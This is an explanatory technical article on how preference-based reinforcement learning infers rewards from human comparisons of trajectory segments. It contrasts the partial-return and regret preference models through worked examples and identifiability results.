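# Partial return versus regret in human comparisons of trajectories

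## How machines learn from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods use people's judgements of which of two examples of a machine's behaviour is better to train the machine to act. The people who compare the examples, called raters, don't have to write down a goal or give a score. An algorithm infers what the raters value from many of these choices, then trains the machine to produce more of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a broader term that also covers other kinds of feedback, such as ratings.

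To infer values from raters' choices, the computer needs an assumption about how raters choose. The older and far more common assumption is that they favour the behaviour that collected more reward while they were watching. This reward is called the partial return. The other main assumption is that raters judge how well the machine chose its actions, as measured by regret, the amount by which those actions fell short of the best ones available. The two assumptions often predict the same choices. When they don't, a computer that relies on the wrong one can learn the wrong goal even when raters answer sincerely.

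### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. For example, a person might be walking through a grid of streets to a railway station and want to get there soon. The state is whatever matters for what happens next, in this case the corner where the walker stands. The action is what the walker does at that corner, which can be going a block toward the station, going a block away from it, or waiting for a shuttle bus. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. Walking is deterministic, since a block toward the station always ends one block nearer. Waiting is random. In any given minute, there is a one in four chance that the shuttle arrives and drops the walker a block from the station within that minute. Otherwise, the walker is still on the corner a minute later. "Markov" means that the next state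 depends only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there.

A reward is a number attached to each step. If every minute brings a reward of −1, the walker collects the most reward by arriving as soon as possible. The station is a terminal state, meaning the task ends there and no further reward follows. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Many tasks also have a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0, only the next minute counts, and since all three actions take a minute, the walker would have no reason to choose one over another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the regret account, sets γ to 1 unless otherwise stated, and the numbers below also use γ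 = 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Three quantities follow from it, and the whole dispute uses them:

- V*(s), the optimal value of a state, is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy.
- Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
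- A*(s,a), the optimal advantage, is Q*(s,a) minus V*(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for any worse one.

Put the walker four blocks from the station. The best plan is to walk straight there, so V* is −4.

| Action | Where the minute ends | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk toward the station | 3 blocks away | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0 |
| Wait for the shuttle | 1 block away (chance ¼) or still 4 (chance ¾) | −1 − ¼ − 3 = −4.25 | −0.25 |
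| Walk away from the station | 5 blocks away | −1 − 5 = −6 | −2 |

All three actions earn the same immediate reward, −1, so the reward for that minute does not distinguish a sensible walker from a lost one, but the advantage does. A walker who waits for the shuttle and gets lucky arrives in two minutes instead of four, even though waiting was the slightly worse decision. A rater who saw this might reasonably approve of the result or disapprove of the gamble.

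In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person supplies the reward function. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that engineers typically take the objective and the dynamics as given and ask whether they can compute the best policy. This works for a task like walking to the station, but nobody knows quite what formula to write for a robot that should scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the egg example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and point out that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg, though, and learning from comparisons uses that ability.

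### Why raters see segments

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Raters usually see segments, which are short stretches cut from trajectories, partly because full trajectories can be too long to compare. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give the example of a self-driving car, where no one can sensibly compare two drives that each last for hours. In a theoretical task that never ends, a full trajectory is infinite, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, observe that this is more data than a person can process.

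Christiano and colleagues chose a clip length by weighing raters' time against how much the system learned. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single frames, and the answers were much more useful. With very short clips, raters took a while to understand what they were seeing; with longer ones, the comparison time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth held. The system learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Relative to earlier work in which people compared whole trajectories, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

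There is also a statistical reason to use short segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per segment, with an episode of H steps cut into m equal segments. (These are verdicts on single segments, not comparisons, but the same S-shaped curve turns reward into a probability.) The paper's upper bound on how much reward the learner forgoes while learning contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and the paper proves that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. If H·r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one verdict on the whole episode and about 12 with a verdict on each quarter. Longer segments are worse because their summed rewards can be so large, positive or negative, that the verdict is almost always the same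 and therefore carries little information. When the learner received the actual sum of rewards for each segment, cutting more finely hardly helped.

Assmus and colleagues find, in theory and experiment, that segments can be too short as well as too long. The program that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

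Cutting also leaves out some of the consequences of behaviour, which matters more for the present subject. A complete walk to the station includes all its consequences, but a two-minute clip from the middle stops while the walker is still on the way, so the rater has to decide whether the minutes still to come should count. The two clips may also start on different corners. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that different starting points make a comparison harder to interpret, but reported that their method still worked.

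### From comparisons to a policy

The computer usually fits a reward function to the comparisons first, then runs reinforcement learning on that function as if it were the real one.

Each data point in the fitting stage is a triple of segment σ₁, segment σ₂, and a label μ with two entries. The label is (1, 0) if the rater preferred σ₁, (0, 1) if the rater preferred σ₂, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues also let raters answer that they could not compare the two, and discarded those pairs. The segments come with no reward information. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good each one was. In the simulated robot tasks, fitting to comparisons also worked much better than fitting to true reward totals, but in the Atari games neither was consistently better.

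Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the computer needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater picks one segment over the other. Nearly everyone uses the logistic one. Give each segment a score, and let the probability depend on the difference:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(σ₂) − score(σ₁)))

The symbol ≻ means "is the rater's choice over". Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparisons. Researchers also describe it as a Boltzmann distribution over the two scores, and economists and psychologists call a general version the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who will win from the gap between two players'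 points.

The computer then adjusts its reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons in the data:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ],  with score(σ) = ______

Suppose the current reward function implies an 88% chance that the rater picks σ₁. The comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the rater picks σ₁ and about 2.13 if the rater picks σ₂. Confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss, so the fitting procedure adjusts the reward function to avoid them.

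The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so when the score is a sum of rewards and the segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The size of the rewards also determines how consistent the rater is assumed to be, so multiplying them all by ten describes a rater who almost never wavers. The plain logistic curve implies that raters stop making mistakes once the gap is wide enough, but people still make some. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

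The second stage uses standard reinforcement learning to train a policy on the reward function. In the 2017 system the two stages ran side by side. As the policy acted, the system sent clips of its behaviour to a rater, refitted the reward function to all the answers so far, and trained the policy on the new version. The team got worse results when it collected comparisons only at the start. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. When comparisons were collected throughout training, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the system taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which there was no existing reward function.

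Some later systems work offline rather than in a loop. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes how the computer in these systems fits the reward function to a fixed set of comparisons, uses it to label a fixed log of past behaviour, and runs an off-the-shelf learning algorithm on the labelled log. Some methods drop the reward function and fit a policy directly to the comparisons.

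### The blank in the loss

The loss above does not define the score, so it is under-specified until someone chooses a preference model, as Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022. In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote the score in a general form, as the sum of some function g over the segment's steps. The score is partial return if g is the reward, and negated regret if g is the optimal advantage. Marklund and Van Roy prefer a score equal to the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come. The debate over partial return and regret is about how to define the score, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

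Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by its partial return, the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Marklund and Van Roy credit them with popularising this score, and later papers routinely cite them for it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips this way and did not test partial return against another score. In many of their experiments, a program replaced the human rater and always chose the clip with the higher total reward, so the assumption was true by construction. Their experiments with real people show that the method can produce good behaviour from human answers, but this could happen even if people were not adding up rewards.

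Partial return remains the default preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it the most common one, and Assmus and colleagues (2026) write that most of the literature assumes it. Both teams study alternatives, so they have some reason to present partial return as standard, but work by researchers with no stake in the question supports them. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns image-based reward functions, presents the Bradley-Terry formula over summed rewards as common practice. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an off-road navigation robot in simulation from 350 human comparisons, using a discounted sum of predicted rewards as the score without discussing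 any other.

How much the choice of preference model matters depends on the task. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that RLHF is now also an important tool for deploying "the latest machine learning systems". The best known of these are language models, for which a rater typically compares two answers to one prompt, and the training treats each answer as a single decision with nothing after it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this effectively removes the differences between preference models. The differences matter again when one decision leads to another, as with a robot or a person walking to the station, and the same team expects them to matter for language models trained on longer chains of decisions.

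## What partial return and regret each measure

Partial return and regret both score a segment using the same reward function. Partial return uses only the rewards within the segment. Regret also uses the optimal values V*, so it depends on where the segment starts and ends. In its full form, regret removes the effect of luck in the state transitions.

### Partial return

Write a segment as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, with n actions and n + 1 states, and let rₜ be the reward for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Then:

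partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂))

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. A discounted version multiplies each rₜ by γᵗ. Christiano and colleagues left out discounting and noted that this could amount to assuming the rater doesn't care when things happen in the clip. That assumption is mild for clips of one or two seconds.

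Partial return is easy to compute and can be judged without knowing what happens after the clip, but it can therefore miss the later consequences of what happens in the clip. In chess, if the only reward comes with the result, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero, even one in which a player blunders away the queen. Knox and colleagues say that partial return and regret will disagree in chess, go and soccer, and in any task where the aim is to reach a goal quickly.

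### Regret when nothing is random

Regret is simplest when every action has a certain result. Before a step, the most the machine can still collect is V*(sₜ). After the step it has received rₜ, and the most it can still collect is V*(sₜ₊₁). The regret of the step is the difference:

regret_d(step t) = V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

The d stands for deterministic. A best action loses nothing, so its regret is zero. To get the regret of a segment, add up the steps. With two steps the sum is:

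V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁) + V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)

V*(s₁) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every state in the middle of a longer segment, and only the two ends remain:

regret_d(σ) = V*(s₀) − [partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ)]

So partial return is still part of the formula. Regret gives a segment credit for ending somewhere good and expects more of one that started somewhere good. Since less regret is better, the score is negated regret, and the preference model becomes:

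P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose a corridor has cells 0, 1 and 2 and a goal at cell 3. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so V* is −3, −2, −1 and 0 for cells 0 to 3. One segment goes from cell 1 to the goal, and the other goes from cell 2 back to cell 0.

| Segment | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0 |
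| 2 → 1 → 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4 |

Each step in the wrong direction has a regret of 2, because the machine loses reward for the step and will lose more to undo it. The partial return model gives the segment that reaches the goal a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while the regret model gives it about 0.98. Knox and colleagues draw a pair of segments with these same scores on a small grid, and suspect that their readers will also prefer the one that heads for the goal.

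The probability of 0.98 depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward for each step were −0.1 instead of −1, the gap in regret would be 0.4 and the probability would be about 0.6. The partial return model would still give 0.5, because rescaling the rewards keeps the two partial returns equal.

The partial returns are tied in the corridor example, but in other cases they can favor the wrong clip. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car speeding near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and ends up heading for the wall, about to crash. In the other, it starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5, that the crash is unavoidable by the end of the first clip, and that a scrape was the best possible result in the second.

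| Clip | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the partial return model gives a probability above 99% that a person will prefer the clip of the car about to crash, because the clip ends before the crash. The regret model gives nearly all the probability to the clip of the escape.

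### Removing luck

When actions have random results, the deterministic formula can give a worse decision a better score. In the earlier example, the walker is four blocks from the station, where V* is −4, and waits for the shuttle. If the shuttle comes, the walker has spent one minute and is one block away, so regret_d is −4 − (−1 − 1) = −2. Walking straight toward the station is the better decision, but its regret_d is 0, which is a worse score.

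Knox and colleagues wanted a score that is zero for every optimal segment and positive for every other one, whatever happens by chance. They therefore measured the luck in each step, as the value of what actually followed minus the value the action had on average:

luck(step t) = [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding this to regret_d cancels the part in square brackets:

regret(step t) = V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = −A*(sₜ, aₜ)

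For the walker who waits, Q* is −4.25. The luck is +2.25 if the shuttle comes and −0.75 if it doesn't, which averages out to zero given the one in four chance. The regret is −2 + 2.25 = 0.25 in the lucky case and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the unlucky one. Either way it matches the advantage of −0.25 worked out earlier. Over a whole segment:

regret(σ) = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + … + A*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

With discounting, each term is again multiplied by γ to the power t. The formula for a step no longer includes the reward or the next state. An action's outcome now matters only because it determines the state in which the machine makes its next decision.

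Regret takes more work to compute than partial return because it uses V* and Q*, which depend on the reward function being learned. Each time the fitting procedure changes the rewards, the best policy may change too, and the procedure has to compute or approximate the values again. Knox and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and in its basic form also has to solve the whole task repeatedly.

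### Good decisions and good results

Leaving the luck in gives a different preference model. Its score is the change in expected return:

change in expected return(σ) = partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

This is regret_d with its sign reversed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a separate preference model because, when chance affects the outcome, it measures how well things turned out, while regret measures how good the decisions were.

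A lottery ticket shows the difference between partial return and regret. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Its average payout is 1, so buying it loses 1 on average, and the best decision is to keep the money.

| What happens | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket loses | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Ticket wins | 98 | 98 | 1 |

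If a rater compares the winning ticket with no ticket, the model that uses change in expected return predicts that the rater will almost certainly prefer the winning ticket. The regret model puts that probability at only 27%. If the rater compares the winning ticket with the losing one, the regret model assigns each a 50% chance of being preferred, because the decision was the same.

*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, an article on errors in judging decisions, favors regret. It allows that people may congratulate a lottery winner on their luck, but argues that winners and losers both deserve blame for playing, since players lose so much money on average. However, someone who wants to know what the rater values would also want to know that winning is better than losing, and regret leaves that out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two kinds of comparison together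 contain more information than either alone. Their example pairs regret with partial return, which in this lottery equals the change in expected return.

In another, less artificial example, a delivery vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. A sheep at one of the exits carries a penalty of 50 and ends the task. Of the two paths compared, change in expected return favours the one that ends in the better place, and regret favours the one that shows the better decisions.

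### Other meanings of "regret"

The regret of a segment is a number, whereas regret in everyday speech is a feeling. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* gives a widely accepted definition from psychology, in which people feel regret when they realise or imagine that a different decision would have left them better off, and blame themselves. The article traces this idea to regret theory in economics, which compares the outcome of the chosen option with the outcomes of the rejected options and calls a favourable comparison "rejoicing". A segment's regret has no counterpart to rejoicing because it is never negative, and the rater is usually judging somebody else's decisions. Somebody with a losing ticket will probably feel more regret than somebody with a winning one, but both tickets have a regret of 1 in the table.

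Online learning theory, which studies algorithms that must make predictions as data arrive, uses "regret" differently. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, sees the true number, and incurs a loss equal to the squared difference. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss from repeating the best single guess in every round, which can be identified only after the game ends. The regret of a segment instead compares each action with the one that was best on average at the time. If you didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won, your regret in hindsight is large, but your decision has zero regret in the segment sense because not buying was the better choice on average.

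Orabona traces the idea of regret to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the name because it seemed "charged with emotion". Savage also worried that it would lead people to think the loss necessarily becomes known.

### When the models agree

Regret and change in expected return give the same predictions whenever transitions are deterministic, because there are no effects of chance to remove. Regret and partial return also agree if, in addition, the two segments start in the same state and both end in terminal states. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, leaving only the difference in partial return.

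The corridor shows why each condition matters:

- **All conditions hold.** One segment goes from cell 1 straight to the goal, and the other steps back to cell 0 first. The partial returns are −2 and −4, the regrets are 0 and 2, and both models give the direct route 88%. (The shorter segment can wait at the goal, at no cost, so that the lengths match.)
- **The starts differ.** One segment goes to the goal from cell 2 and the other from cell 0, both directly. The partial return model gives the shorter trip 88%, though the only fault of the longer one is that it began farther away. The regret model gives each 50%.
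- **The segments stop early.** From cell 1, one segment steps to cell 2 and the other to cell 0. Now the partial return model gives each 50%, and the regret model gives the step toward the goal 88%.

The lottery violates the remaining condition, that nothing is random. Change in expected return still agrees with partial return in this case, because its starting and final values drop out as before.

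These conditions also explain why the choice of preference model matters so little for two language-model answers to the same prompt.

When the conditions fail, a rater may still use only some of the terms. Knox and colleagues wrote a more general score that puts a separate weight on each of three quantities:

| Preference model | Weight on V*(start) | Weight on partial return | Weight on V*(end) |
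|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in expected return | −1 | 1 | 1 |

They included expected return because they found it plausible that raters notice where a segment ends but ignore where it began. Bootstrapped return is the same, except that it replaces V*(end) with the rater's own estimate. If two segments start in the same state, the value of that state cancels, and the models in the last two rows of the table make identical predictions.

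### What the regret model assumes about raters

Like the partial return model, the regret model assumes that choices follow the logistic curve, but its other assumptions are more demanding. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes raters can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, which will be less true when raters have little expertise. For example, a beginner watching two chess clips may not see which player made the worse mistake. Knox and colleagues compare this to a common assumption in imitation learning, where a machine copies people's demonstrations and treats them as optimal or nearly so.

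Marklund and Van Roy think that regret requires too much of raters in many applications. Optimal values are correct by definition, so a rater can follow them only with correct beliefs about how the world works and how best to act in it. Yet one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well. Partial return avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the rater's beliefs about what comes next don't affect the choice, which Marklund and Van Roy find contrary to common sense.

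The regret model also assumes that raters favour a good decision over a lucky result, which there is reason to doubt. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment. All 692 participants read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

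| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision was the same in every case, so participants judging only decision quality would have given equal ratings within each row. The effect was smaller but still present among people who said that outcomes should not count. The average rating stayed above zero even after a failure, so the participants weren't judging by the result alone. They were rating single decisions in writing, and raters who see two segments side by side may behave differently.

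Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either regret or change in expected return, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. Their own human comparisons can't show which measure people follow, because they come from a task with no randomness, where the two are identical.

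## What unlimited comparisons can reveal about the goal

Only experiments can show whether people judge by regret. A separate question, which Knox and colleagues call normative, is which way of judging would be more useful if raters could follow either one. To study it, they imagine a rater who follows one preference model perfectly and answers an unlimited number of comparisons, and they ask whether the answers contain enough information to work out the best behaviour. If they don't, collecting more of the same comparisons can't help.

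### What "identifiable" means

The test begins with a task, a hidden reward function, a hidden discount factor and a segment length. The rater compares every pair of segments of that length infinitely many times, choosing each time with the probability the preference model gives. A learner that knows the preference model then looks for a reward function and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for any task and segment length, every solution has the same set of optimal policies as the hidden originals.

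The learner doesn't have to recover the true rewards, since many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions indistinguishable if they would produce the same data. This ambiguity does no harm if the two functions also have the same optimal policies.

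A preference model counts as failing if the learner could go wrong in even one task, so a failure does not indicate how often problems arise in practice.

### Why regret passes

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The argument has five steps:

1. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is a best one, and positive regret otherwise.
2. The rater picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time. Zero-regret segments therefore tie with each other and beat all the rest, so the comparisons show which segments they are.
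3. Every best action appears in at least one of these segments, because a segment can start with that action and continue optimally. Together, the top-ranked segments give a complete list of the best actions in every state.
4. The optimal policies are exactly those that use only actions on the list.
5. The learned reward function reproduces the rater's choice probabilities, so it produces the same ranking, the same list and the same optimal policies.

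The proof assumes only that the rater favours the trajectory with lower regret more than half the time and chooses each equally often when regrets are equal. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers a rater who never makes a mistake.

In other ways the theorem's requirements are demanding. It requires unlimited answers about every pair of segments, and even on a 10-by-10 grid, Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments. The learner must also calculate regret exactly. Much of the information comes from planning the rater has already done, whereas a rater who adds up rewards leaves the planning to the learner.

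### Gambles and a rater who never errs

Partial return fails the test when the rater makes no mistakes. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that yields a reward of either r_win or −10 with equal probability. The task ends after either action, so the rater can compare only three segments: the safe action, a winning gamble and a losing gamble.

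| Prize | Average value of the gamble | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | Gamble | Win, then safe, then loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | −0.5 | Safe | Win, then safe, then loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

A rater who judges by partial return gives the same answers in both tasks, and would for any prize above zero. The learner can't tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9, so it may turn down a gamble it should take. Change in expected return has the same weakness because it also depends on luck. Regret distinguishes the two tasks because it measures how good the decision to gamble was.

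Knox and colleagues explain the failure with utility theory. Ranking outcomes gives an ordinal utility function, which shows that a win is better than safety but not by how much. Decisions about risk need a cardinal utility function, which also shows the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

Partial return can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose a machine can end a task at once with a penalty of 4, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 1, for a total of 2, but worse if each has a penalty of 3, for a total of 6. A rater who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases, so the answers don't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed segment length by making the detour longer.

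One remedy is to have raters compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole trajectories. A rater who had to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself would gamble for a prize of 11 and refuse for a prize of 9. Varying the odds would also reveal the chance of winning above which the gamble is worth taking, which is 48% for a prize of 11 and 53% for a prize of 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of lotteries determine everything about the reward function that affects which lottery has the higher average return.

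*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives the example of a lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Someone who would rather have the machine sit idle must think a crash is more than nine times as bad as a success is good, counting idleness as zero.

It is hard to show a person a probability distribution, but a large batch of samples can approximate one. In *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), a rater compares two batches of trajectories, each produced by a different policy. As the batches grow, their average returns approach the policies' true values, so comparing batches becomes almost the same as comparing policies. By the paper's bound, halving the smallest difference the rater can reliably detect takes roughly four times as many trajectories. Zhang and Ying also note that people may not be able to add up the returns in a large batch accurately.

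### What mistakes reveal

Real raters do make mistakes, and this can help partial return. If raters follow the logistic curve, the probability P of choosing one segment over another shows the gap between their partial returns:

gap = log(P / (1 − P))

A rater who picks a segment 75% of the time, for example, values it at about 1.1 more than the alternative. Skalse and colleagues point out that a rater who errs in this way reveals more about the reward function than one who never errs.

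In principle, this is enough to solve the problem of the gamble, but it could take many comparisons. With a prize of 11, a logistic rater chooses the safe option over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons. With a prize of 9, it happens about once in 8,000. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the rates would be 25% and 29%, and the two prizes would be much easier to tell apart.

Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on small grids, using 3,000 comparisons per grid. One cell was safe and gave a reward of 50, while entering a risky cell led to a win or a loss with equal probability. The table shows the number of grids, out of ten, on which the learned policy was close to optimal.

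| Win / loss | Regret, with or without noise | Partial return, no noise | Partial return, logistic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1000 / −50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With noise, partial return succeeded in one of the two settings where it had failed. The raters in this test followed their assigned model exactly, so the results don't show what would happen with human raters.

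The more serious objection is that the extra information depends on the exact form of the mistakes. Noise in these models usually represents human error, and Knox and colleagues call relying on error with such a specific structure an "undesirable crutch" for an algorithm. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves a related result for utilities that are weighted sums of features. With Bradley-Terry noise, a learner can estimate the weights efficiently from comparisons it did not choose, which is sometimes impossible without noise.

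Economists have the same difficulty. *Time will tell* (2018) states that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, and that nobody can check those assumptions because utility is not directly observable. The paper proposes using response times as additional evidence.

A small error in the assumed noise can reverse a decision. Suppose a gamble has a one in five chance of winning 5 and otherwise loses 1, so it is worth 0.2 on average. The rater follows the logistic curve but answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. A learner that doesn't allow for the random answers will estimate the win at about 2.5 and the loss at about −0.8, relative to a safe action worth 0. It then values the gamble at about −0.1 and turns it down, however much data it has.

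### A constant added to every reward

Partial return has another problem that noise doesn't solve. When segments have equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, but it can change the best policy.

In the corridor example, each step has a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the machine should now avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. The table shows two moves from cell 2, which is next to the goal. It uses a discount factor of 0.9 so that an endless walk has a finite value.

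| Reward per step | Move | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Into the goal | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | Back to cell 1 | −1 | 1.71 |
| +1 | Into the goal | +1 | 9 |
| +1 | Back to cell 1 | +1 | 0 |

The two moves tie on partial return under both reward functions. A rater who judges by regret favours the goal under one reward function and the retreat under the other, so the learner can tell which reward function is correct.

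The constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each one's total reward. This is true of tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps. Christiano and colleagues, among others, gave their tasks a fixed length. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is common partly because partial return does badly without it, though they know of nobody who has given that reason. Fixing the length also means deciding what reward the machine gets in the time left after it reaches the goal, and that decision can change which policy is best. Other teams have normalised the learned rewards or penalised large ones, which selects a constant without basing the choice on the raters' comparisons.

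Comparing segments of different lengths does provide evidence about the constant. Skalse and colleagues allow a rater to compare a single step with an empty segment, which has a return of zero. A logistic rater picks the step 27% of the time if its reward is −1 and 73% if it is +1. Knox and colleagues address the same problem in their experiments by including segments that end early and earn nothing afterwards.

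### A discount factor that leaves no trace

Partial return also fails when segments are one step long and the learner doesn't know the discount factor γ. The reward for a segment's first step counts in full whatever γ is, so one-step comparisons contain no information about γ.

Suppose a machine can take a reward of 1 and finish, or take 0 now and 2 on the next step. If γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and is the better choice. If γ is 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8. The individual steps have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in both cases, so a rater who compares them by partial return gives the same answers whichever γ is true. Regret includes the value of the next state, which depends on γ, so taking the 1 has a regret of 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. A learner using regret-based comparisons may still not find the true γ, but it will find rewards and a discount factor that together give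 the right optimal policies.

The problem disappears if the discount factor γ is known, as Skalse and colleagues assume throughout. Knox and colleagues connect the problem to language models, where a segment is usually one step. But when each answer counts as a single decision, there is no later reward to discount, so not knowing γ does no harm.

There may also be no true γ. Knox and colleagues note that people don't usually discount the future by a constant factor per step, which is a problem for both preference models.

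### What each kind of comparison leaves open

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues for the view that regret has better identifiability than partial return. This is true under their definition, which uses segments of equal length and an unknown discount factor. Skalse and colleagues find partial return much more informative under different conditions. The table gives their results for a known discount factor. "Shaping" means potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward for each step. Shaping never changes the optimal policies.

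| Source of information | What remains unknown | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic comparisons of segments of any length, by partial return | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories, by return | Some shaping; rewards for steps the machine can never reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments, by partial return | The scale of the rewards; in some tasks, everything except their order and which are zero | Not always |
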